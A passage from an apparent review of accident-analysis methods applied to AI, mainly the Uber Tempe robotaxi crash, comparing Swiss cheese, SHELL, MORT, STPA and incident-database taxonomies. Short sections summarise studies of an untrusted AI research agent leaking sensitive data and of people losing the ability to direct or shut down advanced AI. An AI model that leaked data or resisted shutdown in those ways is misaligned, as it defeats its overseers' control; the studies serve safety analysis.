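| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
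| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, which left enough time to stop. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, it represented Herzberg as a series of objects that either stood still or moved parallel to the car, while she was walking steadily across the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by using the pedestrian's observed movement, which required it to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

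At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, which also cause phantom braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

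The one-second delay was probably not the main reason for the high impact speed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. If it had braked immediately but within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph, because braking limited to a build-up of 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With the same maximum braking, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Earlier recognition would have helped far more. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

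The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

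That left the operator as the main defence. She was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It attributed the operator's inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

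Uber had reason to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from cameras inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But supervisors reviewed the video rarely, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

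Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with someone in it. At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. Tests found a level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that strongly indicated impairment.

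### The Haddon matrix

The Haddon matrix is a standard tool in injury prevention. Its original version has rows for the driver, the vehicle, the physical environment and the social environment, and columns for the periods before, during and after a crash. Each cell lists the measures that could prevent or reduce harm at that point.

Injury-prevention researchers have proposed a version for level 4 and level 5 vehicles with six rows: people, vehicle software, vehicle hardware, communications networks, roads and the social environment. Each row is also treated as a slice of cheese, and a missing measure is a hole that a measure in another row might cover. An analyst works through a plausible crash cell by cell and turns the gaps into scenarios for engineers to test before release.

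The researchers are mainly concerned with assumptions that designers do not know they are making. They give the example of airbags, whose designers assumed that passengers would be the size of an adult man and sit upright. The airbags killed children and shorter women in front seats, and manufacturers kept installing them as the deaths continued.

The proposal does not analyse a real crash, but the Tempe crash shows how the matrix could expose such an assumption. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. Yet the engineers had not included crossing mid-block among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. In the "before" column, the training belongs in the row for people and the omission in the row for software. An analyst who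 filled in both cells would have seen that Uber was training operators for a hazard that the software did not allow for.

The matrix also covers the road. Beside the crash site, the central reservation had an X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the brick with rocks that are hard to walk on. The NTSB describes this layout but does not list it as a cause. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg had reached the central reservation, so the brick area may have played no part.

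The third column covers rescue and treatment. The Swiss cheese model leaves these out because it ends when the hazard causes harm. In Tempe, police arrived four minutes after the emergency call and the fire department's medical unit eight minutes after it. The NTSB judged the response adequate, so an analyst would find no obvious gap in it.

The matrix's 18 cells are much easier to fill in after a crash than before one. An analyst in 2017 could have listed hundreds of hazards, and the matrix includes no method for ranking them. Its value before a crash depends on whether the analyst would have treated the mismatch between training and software as urgent, and no published test has shown whether this is so.

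### The SHELL model

SHELL stands for software, hardware, environment and liveware, meaning people. The second L is the person at the centre of the model. Analysts look for mismatches between that person and each of the other four elements, such as a warning light that the driver cannot see in sunlight.

Rahardjo and colleagues combine these four interfaces with five layers: governance and policy, perception, planning and decision-making, control and actuation, and the human–machine interface. An analyst first assigns each failure in a crash to a layer, then identifies the interface at which it arose. A takeover alert that is too faint, for example, is a hole in the human–machine interface layer caused by a mismatch between a person and software. A badly calibrated sensor is a hole in perception, which they trace to the interface between people and hardware because somebody has to maintain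 the sensor. The second step helps the company decide what to repair, since a perception failure could call for a new network, a cleaner lens or a different maintenance schedule.

Other human-factors methods can also identify which part of a person's awareness failed: noticing something, understanding it or anticipating what would happen next. In the Tempe crash, the operator failed at noticing, so a clearer display of the car's planned path would have helped her little while she was looking at her phone.

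Rahardjo and colleagues drew their cases from crash reports that companies submitted to NHTSA between October 2024 and October 2025, along with some official investigations. They conclude that the failures are mostly "socio-technical", arising from people and technology together. However, they do not state how many cases they coded or how often two analysts agreed on a code, and they call for quantitative validation. Their method also favours this conclusion, because they excluded purely mechanical failures unrelated to automation and every SHELL interface has a person on at least one side.

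They did not analyse the Tempe crash. The table sorts its main findings according to their definitions.

| Finding | Layer | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian | Perception | None |
| The software discarded her track and did not predict that she would cross | Perception or planning | None |
| The software held back the brakes and did not alert the operator | Planning, control or human–machine interface | People–software for the missing alert; none for the braking |
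| Volvo's emergency braking was off because the two systems clashed | Perception and control | None |
| The operator was watching her phone | Human–machine interface | People–hardware (the phone) or people–software (too much trust in the automation) |
| Uber removed the second operator | Governance or human–machine interface | People–people |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed the video | Governance | People–people |
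| Uber had no safety division or safety plan | Governance | People–people or people–software |
| Arizona did not review test plans | Governance | People–environment or people–software |
| Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly impaired | None | People–environment |

Only the failure to review the video has exactly one layer and one interface. Another analyst might classify several of the others differently, so the missing figures on agreement between analysts matter.

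Some of the ambiguity comes from the word "software". In the SHELL model it traditionally means rules, policies and procedures, and Rahardjo and colleagues repeat that definition. But when they describe the interface between people and software, they mean computer programs and displays. Uber's missing safety plan is a software problem only in the first sense. An analyst who counted codes across many crashes without settling on one meaning would put missing procedures and confusing displays in the same category.

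Failures with no interface are a greater difficulty because they include some of the most important failures. Volvo's system and Uber's system interfered with each other through their radars and could have sent conflicting commands to the brakes, with no person between them. The analyst could code the engineers' decision to switch Volvo's system off, and the NTSB criticised Uber for removing that protection without fully replacing it. But that code would not record the technical conflict, which Uber and Volvo later resolved by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which braking command takes priority.

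The SHELL model is more useful for analyzing the operator's role. If the analysis cites only "inattention", a company might simply dismiss her and hire someone else. The model's interfaces draw attention to the phone within reach, the automation she had come to trust, the absent colleague and the supervisors who did not check. Uber changed several of these conditions after the crash. It restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

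### The Management Oversight and Risk Tree

The Management Oversight and Risk Tree dates from 1973. The analyst starts at the top with the accident and works down through branches of possible causes, marking each item that was "less than adequate". One set of branches covers the hazard, the people exposed to it and the barriers between them, and another covers the management system that should have maintained those barriers. The tree therefore covers the failed defences that HFACS leaves out.

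Appicharla (2026), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, combines the tree with the Swiss cheese model to analyze the Tempe crash. The hazard is a collision, and the barriers range from federal policy and Arizona's oversight to Uber's engineering processes and its monitoring of operators. Appicharla matches passages from the NTSB's findings to branches of the tree and makes 14 observations. The first is that nobody should assume a person can effectively oversee an automated system. If that is right, the operator was a weak barrier even before she picked up her phone, and the analyst has to ask why management relied on her.

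Appicharla also looks for biases in the decisions behind each weak barrier and reports finding them at every level, from engineers to policymakers. He attributes the inconsistent state rules on testing to omission bias, a tendency to overlook what does not readily come to mind. This is the least convincing part of the study, because one author did it entirely from documents, and the NTSB's account covers what Arizona failed to require but not how officials reached their decisions. They might have overlooked the risk or knowingly accepted it to attract companies. Appicharla himself warns that people who know the outcome of a decision tend to judge it too harshly.

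He also concludes that the NTSB's recommendations do not address the risks of the wider social and technical system. That is hard to reconcile with the recommendations, which asked Uber to complete a safety management system, Arizona to have experts review test plans, and NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them.

His criticism of the technical investigation is stronger. He objects that the NTSB did not examine the machine-learning algorithms, ask whether the training data had omitted relevant examples, or explain why the classification kept changing. The NTSB does attribute the misclassification to Herzberg being away from a crosswalk and the design not accounting for jaywalkers. But elsewhere it says this limitation affected the path the software predicted for a pedestrian. That explains why the software might not predict that a pedestrian would cross, but not why it classified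 a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

Appicharla classifies the gap as inadequate technical information. The training set may have contained too few people pushing bicycles, or the method of combining lidar, radar and camera data may have been at fault. Fixing the first problem would require more examples and fixing the second would require a design change, but the published evidence does not show which Uber needed.

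## The case for analysing control instead of layers

In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was off because it conflicted with Uber's system. A Swiss cheese diagram would show that a slice was missing, but not why. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses on such conflicts. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that many accidents happen without any part breaking, because nobody kept the interactions between the parts within safe limits. Cummings wants to add layers to the Swiss cheese model, whereas Leveson would abandon it.

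### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the devices, which disabled all the rental cars aboard, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries had both worked as their designers intended, so testing each separately would have revealed no fault.

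The Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft, was lost when its software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The software was meant to shut them off when sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not needed at that stage. The programmers had decided to start the software early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded and registered the false signals as a touchdown.

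Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed, and expect the answer "none". That answer depends on what counts as a component. The people who wrote the requirements were also part of the project, and they left out a requirement, so an investigator could record a human error. But the sensors, software and engines would all have passed a check against their specifications before launch.

AI systems can have the same kind of flaw. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for the severity of their illness. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would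 not have exposed the problem. The paper argues that good scores on common measures of accuracy, such as AUC, do not establish that a system is safe.

Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it depends on how a system's parts act together and on their surroundings. She contrasts it with the weight of an aircraft, which an engineer can find by adding up the weights of its parts. Safety also differs from reliability, since a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while polluting everything around it.

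### What a row of slices leaves out

Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as a new way to draw an old idea, that accidents result from a chain of events. In her standard example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers can interrupt the chain by coating the tank with stainless steel or putting a screen around it. She accepts that such barriers can help, but she objects to treating every accident as a sequence of failures and to assuming that the barriers fail independently.

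Her main evidence against independence is Bhopal, one of the five disasters in Reason's 1990 paper. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that reacts violently with water. A refrigeration unit limited the chemical's reactivity. If gas escaped, a scrubber was meant to neutralise it, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain to catch the rest. Then demand for the chemical fell sharply and the company cut costs. It halved its maintenance and operating staff and turned off the refrigeration. By the night of the accident, the scrubber and the flare tower were out of operation for lack of maintenance. Multiplying the failure probabilities of all these devices would have made the disaster seem practically impossible, but the same financial pressure had weakened several of them at once.

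Leveson's theory is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the result. A thermostat is a simple controller that switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it reaches the set temperature. More elaborate controllers also need a process model, which represents the current state of whatever they control. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Leveson's view that accidents often occur when this model does not match the real process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars landing in these terms. Vibration in the legs produced false feedback, which changed the software's process model to "on the ground". The software then gave the command to disable the thrusters, which was correct for that state.

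The same loops extend upwards through an organisation. Managers control engineers through budgets and procedures, regulators control companies through permits, and both receive reports in return. At Bhopal, an audit listed the plant's deficiencies two years before the disaster, and nobody corrected them. A control diagram would show this as feedback that reached a controller without producing a command. In the Swiss cheese diagram, the only arrow runs from the hazard to the harm, so it cannot show information travelling back.

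Dobbe applies the theory to a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A truck crossed the highway, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. Dobbe looks for the limits that should have prevented the crash instead of tracing the chain of events. The NTSB had found that Tesla's design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. It had also found that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing its path, so missing the truck was not a malfunction. Tesla could have prevented long lapses of attention, and it could have improved the vision system or restricted its use to places where such a miss would do no harm.

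### Did Reason treat failures as random?

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, makes a different criticism. Kroll and colleagues describe the Swiss cheese model in a parenthesis as one "in which failure is assumed to be random", without quoting Reason in support. Randomness is easy to confuse with the independence that Leveson criticises. Random failures have no cause or pattern that anyone can find in advance, while independence means that a hole in one slice does not make a hole in another more likely. The holes at Bhopal were connected and had a cause that an auditor could find.

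Reason's texts contradict the charge that the holes arise at random. His advice to look for latent conditions before an accident would be futile if they did, and he holds that even the slips of frontline workers have causes, such as fatigue. In his account, chance affects only the timing of an accident, through local triggers such as the high tide at Zeebrugge and through when the moving holes line up.

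Other readers treat the holes themselves as random, not just the timing. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, states that the holes "open and close at random". Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, repeat an argument that moving holes must eventually line up, however many slices there are, although this could take far longer than the system will be in use. That argument works only if the holes move by chance and nobody finds and closes them. Kroll and colleagues' description therefore fits a common reading of the model better than it fits Reason's own.

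Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies in detail to an earlier book in which Leveson makes similar criticisms. Hopkins argues that Reason's model differs from a row of dominoes, where each fall is sufficient to bring down the next, because the second barrier normally holds when the first one fails. Each failure is therefore necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Hopkins is right about this. *Safety III* states that each event in the Swiss cheese model is both necessary and sufficient for the next, whereas Reason wrote in 1990 that none of the separate chains of causes was enough alone.

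Hopkins also rejects the charge that Reason concentrated on errors by frontline workers. No unsafe act by the crew contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or Columbia. Reason's 1997 book also includes a drawing in which organisational decisions weaken the defences directly. According to Hopkins, Leveson's approach is very similar to Reason's.

He concedes more on independence, admitting in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he adds that "this is not the fault of the model". That is fair to Reason's text, in which poor management can weaken several defences, but less fair to the famous drawing, where nothing connects the slices. An investigator who had only the drawing would have to enter the cost-cutting at Bhopal as a separate hole in each slice, and the record would not show that the holes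 had a common cause.

None of Hopkins's five main points deals with accidents in which every part meets its specification. Reason's framework can accommodate these accidents, since a missing requirement is a latent condition that comes from design. But it has no procedure for finding the missing requirement before the spacecraft launches.

### STPA on a pedestrian crossing

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is such a procedure. It has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas explain with aircraft brakes as their main example. The same steps work for a driverless taxi approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h.

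The analyst begins with the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. For the taxi these might be injury to anyone and damage to vehicles. A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two are enough here:

- **H-1:** the taxi comes too close to a pedestrian.
- **H-2:** the taxi and another vehicle come too close together.

"Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong in this list of hazards. An analyst who starts from broken parts will probably miss cases where nothing breaks. The analyst reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the taxi must keep a safe distance from pedestrians".

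The second step is to draw the control structure, which a table can represent in simplified form.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Permits, recalls | Crash reports |
| Company | Driving software, remote assistants | Software updates, operational design domain, staff rules | Driving logs, incident reports |
| Remote assistant | Driving software | Advice on request | Camera images |
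| Driving software | Brakes | Brake, release | Speed, detected objects |

If the taxi also had a separate emergency braking system, the diagram would show two controllers for one set of brakes. The handbook warns of coordination problems in such arrangements. An analyst who drew the Tempe car this way would have had a reason to ask which controller took priority.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Each entry must include the circumstances, because a command such as braking is dangerous only in some situations.

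| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not command braking while a pedestrian is crossing in front of the taxi | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The software commands hard braking while the crossing is clear and a van is close behind | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | The software commands braking too late to stop before an occupied crossing | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The software releases the brakes before the pedestrian has left the taxi's path | H-1 |

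A type can have several entries. For example, braking too gently for a pedestrian would be another case of "given wrongly". The analyst can also turn "too late" into a number, which gives the engineers a requirement they can test. If the brakes slow the taxi by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the command comes half a second too late to stop before the crossing, the taxi reaches it at about 33 km/h.

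Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances themselves. They also tell analysts to record an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it, because the safeguard may not work. An analyst using the Swiss cheese model would count the taxi's separate emergency brake as a layer of protection, but in STPA the first entry stays in the table even with that brake.

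The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a woman steps onto the crossing from the left and the taxi stops for her. A delivery van in the lane between them rolls forward and hides her. The taxi's sensors are working correctly, but they can no longer detect her. To avoid braking for false detections, the engineers have programmed the perception software to delete any object it hasn't detected for two seconds, and it now deletes the woman. The planning software's process model shows an empty crossing, so the software releases the brakes just as she walks out in front of the van.

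Every part has met its specification. The remedy is a new constraint that the taxi must hold its brakes until it has seen the pedestrian leave the crossing or has a clear view of the whole crossing. But a false detection behind a parked van could then hold the taxi in place for a long time and block traffic, which the analyst would have to add to the table as braking for too long. A second group of scenarios covers correct commands that have no effect, for instance because the brakes are worn.

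### From braking to other AI systems

STPA does not explain why a neural network makes a mistake, and this weakness matters for AI. If an analyst wrote a scenario in which the taxi's network does not recognise the woman because she is half hidden, STPA would identify only what the wrong process model leads to and which constraints might contain it. By contrast, an engineer can find the cause of a mistake in the two-second rule by reading the code.

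Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested how far the method would carry over by using it on three AI systems:

- **Linear regression:** a Dutch early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies. A clinician makes the final decision.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a Canadian system, still in development, that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose.
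- **Transformer-based generation:** text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

Rismani and colleagues concluded that the main concepts and all four steps apply to AI, but need adapting to opaque models, autonomous behaviour and complex outputs. The amount of adaptation depends on the system. An analyst can tell from a linear regression which measurements raise a baby's risk score, but can't tell in the same way why a transformer generated a particular image. It is also harder to agree on what counts as a loss. Everyone wants to avoid a plane crash, but people disagree about whether and how a generated picture harms somebody. The researchers therefore count any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss, and their analysis covers a system's development as well as its operation.

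The result is a guideline called PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. The researchers report that it helps analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to somebody who can reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. Their evidence is their own experience with the method. In some cases they had close contact with the developers that a company's outside critics would rarely get, including monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin system. The study shows that STPA can be used on such systems, but it does not show that another method would have found fewer hazards.

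Two studies from 2025 apply STPA to more advanced AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that the leading AI companies describe looking for hazards through workshops and discussions with experts, without a systematic method. Mylius analysed a company that uses an AI agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The analysis started from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The control structure included people, monitoring software and the agent.

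The analysis listed six losses and 18 hazards, then examined one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the transmission of sensitive data to outsiders. One of the unsafe actions was the responsible team shutting the agent down too late. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommends it as a check on existing safety measures. The demonstration covers four unsafe actions in detail, so it provides little evidence of how complete a full analysis would be.

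Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from the AI-specific fear that people will lose the ability to direct an advanced system or shut it down. In Leveson's theory, every accident is a loss of control in a broader sense, a failure to enforce some limit on the system's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues use this overlap to write prompts about AI for each part of the control loop, from the controller's decision rules to its sensors and delays. They tried the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

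The main change is that AI can be either the controller in the loop or the thing people are trying to control. Barrett and colleagues limited their work to one simple loop during operation. They have not yet fully covered groups of AI agents or systems that alter their own training, and they leave open whether the framework would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

### Ease of use, effort and likelihood

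The Swiss cheese model is appealing partly because it is practical to use. A hospital manager can explain the drawing to a ward in five minutes. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a more realistic replacement, accepts that the model is too simple and too static, but attributes its growing use largely to the clarity of the metaphor. Perneger's survey suggests that people remember the model better than they understand it. STPA is harder to learn. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck at that step.

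Reason's defenders can also say that Leveson expects too much of a picture. *A Critique of Pure Reason*, a blog post hostile to the model, quotes a 2006 paper in which Reason wrote that "it was never intended to be a scientific model" and described it as a means of communication. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as still relevant because its foundations are systemic and high-risk industries continue to use it, though they want researchers to keep developing alternatives. Reason's disclaimer is a good answer to the complaint that the drawing omits feedback, but it is less helpful to anyone who builds a classification on the drawing, as Shappell and Wiegmann did with HFACS and Cummings does with TAIHA, because a classification has to do more than communicate. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that an accident model's assumptions shape the analysis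 and therefore its results.

Layers also protect against causes that nobody has predicted. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove hazards through design. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But they also observe that engineers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. STPA analysts can recommend lifeboats too, but a lifeboat is a last layer of defence, so the example weakens the case for giving up layers altogether.

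Applying STPA to a whole system takes much more effort than analysing a single brake command. The control actions in Mylius's demonstration are numbered up to at least 24, and checking 24 actions for four types of unsafe control means considering 96 combinations. Many of these could be unsafe in more than one situation, and each unsafe action can have several scenarios. Mylius suggests using language models for more of the work. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Older engineering methods can also be slow. Leveson mentions a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, that ran to more than 2,000 pages for one aircraft system.

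Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA is much cheaper than the traditional methods. They report that in many comparisons it found every scenario that the other methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. They also describe cases where an accident had already happened, unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. These claims come from the method's own developers, who refer readers to presentations at their workshops. They name comparisons with fault trees and three similar engineering methods but not with HFACS, so the comparisons do not show whether STPA would find more than a layered analysis of human and organisational error.

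STPA also does not rank its results by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and suggest ranking the results by the seriousness of the losses. VTT, a Finnish research institute, lists prioritisation as an extension to the basic steps. Leveson and Thomas avoid probabilities on principle, because software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a valve does. But a company can measure how often a given version of its software brakes needlessly on a given set of streets, since the situations vary even if the code does not. An analyst using STPA would have listed needless braking before the first robotaxi carried a passenger, but somebody had to sort and count the crash reports to find that possible false detections made up half of the reported crashes in California in 2023.

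## The case for building categories from incident records

An analyst can also build categories by reading many incident reports, grouping the similar ones and naming each group, without deciding in advance that accidents pass through layers or control loops. These categories should fit the failures that AI systems actually have, and analysts should be able to use the number of cases in each to decide which failures to deal with first.

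This approach differs from the layered methods partly in degree, since those can also draw on accident records. Shappell and Wiegmann refined HFACS on hundreds of accidents, but they fitted the results into levels taken from Reason. Researchers who start from the records have no levels to fill, so they can add a category for a neural network's mistake as soon as they find one. But their categories depend heavily on what the records contain.

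### Inferring technical causes from public reports

The AI Incident Database is a collection of news articles and other public reports of harm involving AI. Its editors review submissions, and outside researchers contribute taxonomies for classifying the events. The database's *List of taxonomies* had three entries in 2026. CSET's taxonomy covers the harm and the sector where it occurred. The taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, covers whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The third, Goals, Methods and Failures, focuses on technical causes.

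*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents this third taxonomy, designed for events whose exact cause outsiders seldom know. Airlines have long had to report accidents, and investigators publish their analyses, but AI developers had no such duty in 2022. The annotator therefore starts with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear, then works out the methods used to pursue it and finally the likely failure.

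One example is Incident 72 in the database, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The annotator enters "Translation" as the goal, looks up the methods involved in earlier translation incidents, and draws on specialists' knowledge of how such systems work and fail. The annotator might then add "transformer neural network" as the method and "distributional bias", a skew in the training data, as a cause. The annotator must support each label with a passage from the reports, explain it, and mark it as "known" or "potential".

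By November 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had applied the scheme to 41 incidents, with an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes for each. Of the roughly 300 labels, 49% were "known". The share was probably lower for methods and failure causes, which are the labels that matter most. If every goal was known, it was only about 39%.

Looking up earlier incidents can also spread one annotator's guess. If the first annotator guesses that skewed data caused a mistranslation, the next one finds that guess in the database and has a reason to repeat it. After ten incidents, the database could list ten cases of skewed data that all go back to one person's guess. The "potential" mark protects against this only if people who use the counts separate the labels marked "potential" from the rest.

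### Five sources of risk from one crash

Carl Macrae took the opposite approach and studied a single event in depth. For *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he analysed 48 public documents about the Tempe crash: 18 from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled every relevant detail, merged the labels into broader patterns and compared these with existing theories of accidents. He found 24 patterns under five sources of risk, whose initials form the framework's name, SOTEC.

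| Source of risk | Where it arises | One pattern | Evidence from Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Connections between parts of the system | Test permeabilities | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and safety management | Supervisory degradation | Uber cut the crew from two operators to one |
| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | Capability constraints | The software could not brake hard once it judged a crash unavoidable |
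| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Learning lag | Near misses, including a car driving on the pavement, reportedly waited days for review |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Performative production | Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles driven autonomously |

The patterns identify problems that the broader categories of HFACS would hide. An analyst using HFACS could put the backlog of near misses under resource management, along with every other shortage of staff or money. "Learning lag" is more specific and suggests testing no more cars than the staff can learn from.

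Macrae's patterns overlap. He codes the one-second delay before emergency braking as a "disruption amplifier" because it let a small problem grow, and as "sensitivity smoothing" because Uber introduced it to make the ride less jerky. The delay also contributes to "failure cascades" and "invisible automation", but it probably made little difference to the impact speed. The number of patterns that include a fault therefore doesn't measure how much the fault mattered.

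The framework also rests partly on prior theory, as Macrae drew on Reason's work for the organisational source and on Leveson's for the technological one. Much of the evidence for the cultural patterns comes from press reports that relied on people inside the company, whereas the NTSB established most of the technical facts. Macrae calls the framework provisional. Although one crash can show that a pattern exists, researchers would need to study many to learn how common it is.

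### Crash reports and pre-crash scenarios

Driving is one of the few uses of AI with many records of physical harm. Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report their collisions. The cars' sensors also record how nearby road users moved, and the NTSB investigates some of the worst crashes. Researchers learn about most other AI incidents only from news stories.

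Researchers can also borrow categories from decades of work on human drivers. A pre-crash scenario describes how the vehicles were moving just before a crash and what made it imminent. Khan and colleagues cite a set of 36 scenarios that covered 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles in the United States from 2011 to 2015.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, sorted 322 Californian crashes of cars in autonomous mode into 24 of these scenarios. The most common, with 105 crashes (33%), was "rear-end/lead vehicle stopped", which applies when, for example, an automated car is waiting at a red light and another vehicle hits it from behind. The researchers also wrote rules that assign the scenarios automatically, and these were right for 98.1% of the crashes. They can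 be this accurate because they use visible facts such as direction, position and changes of speed. For the same reason, the code for a rear-end crash does not show why the driver behind failed to stop.

Classifying crashes involves choices even when the facts are visible. Of the 322 crashes, 199 (62%) happened at or near an intersection. But the typology's intersection scenarios cover only vehicles travelling in different directions, so they include just 17 crashes (5%). A city that wants safer intersections would need the first figure, while a developer testing how its software handles crossing traffic would need the second, especially since 40% of those 17 crashes caused at least moderate damage, compared with about 17% of all the crashes.

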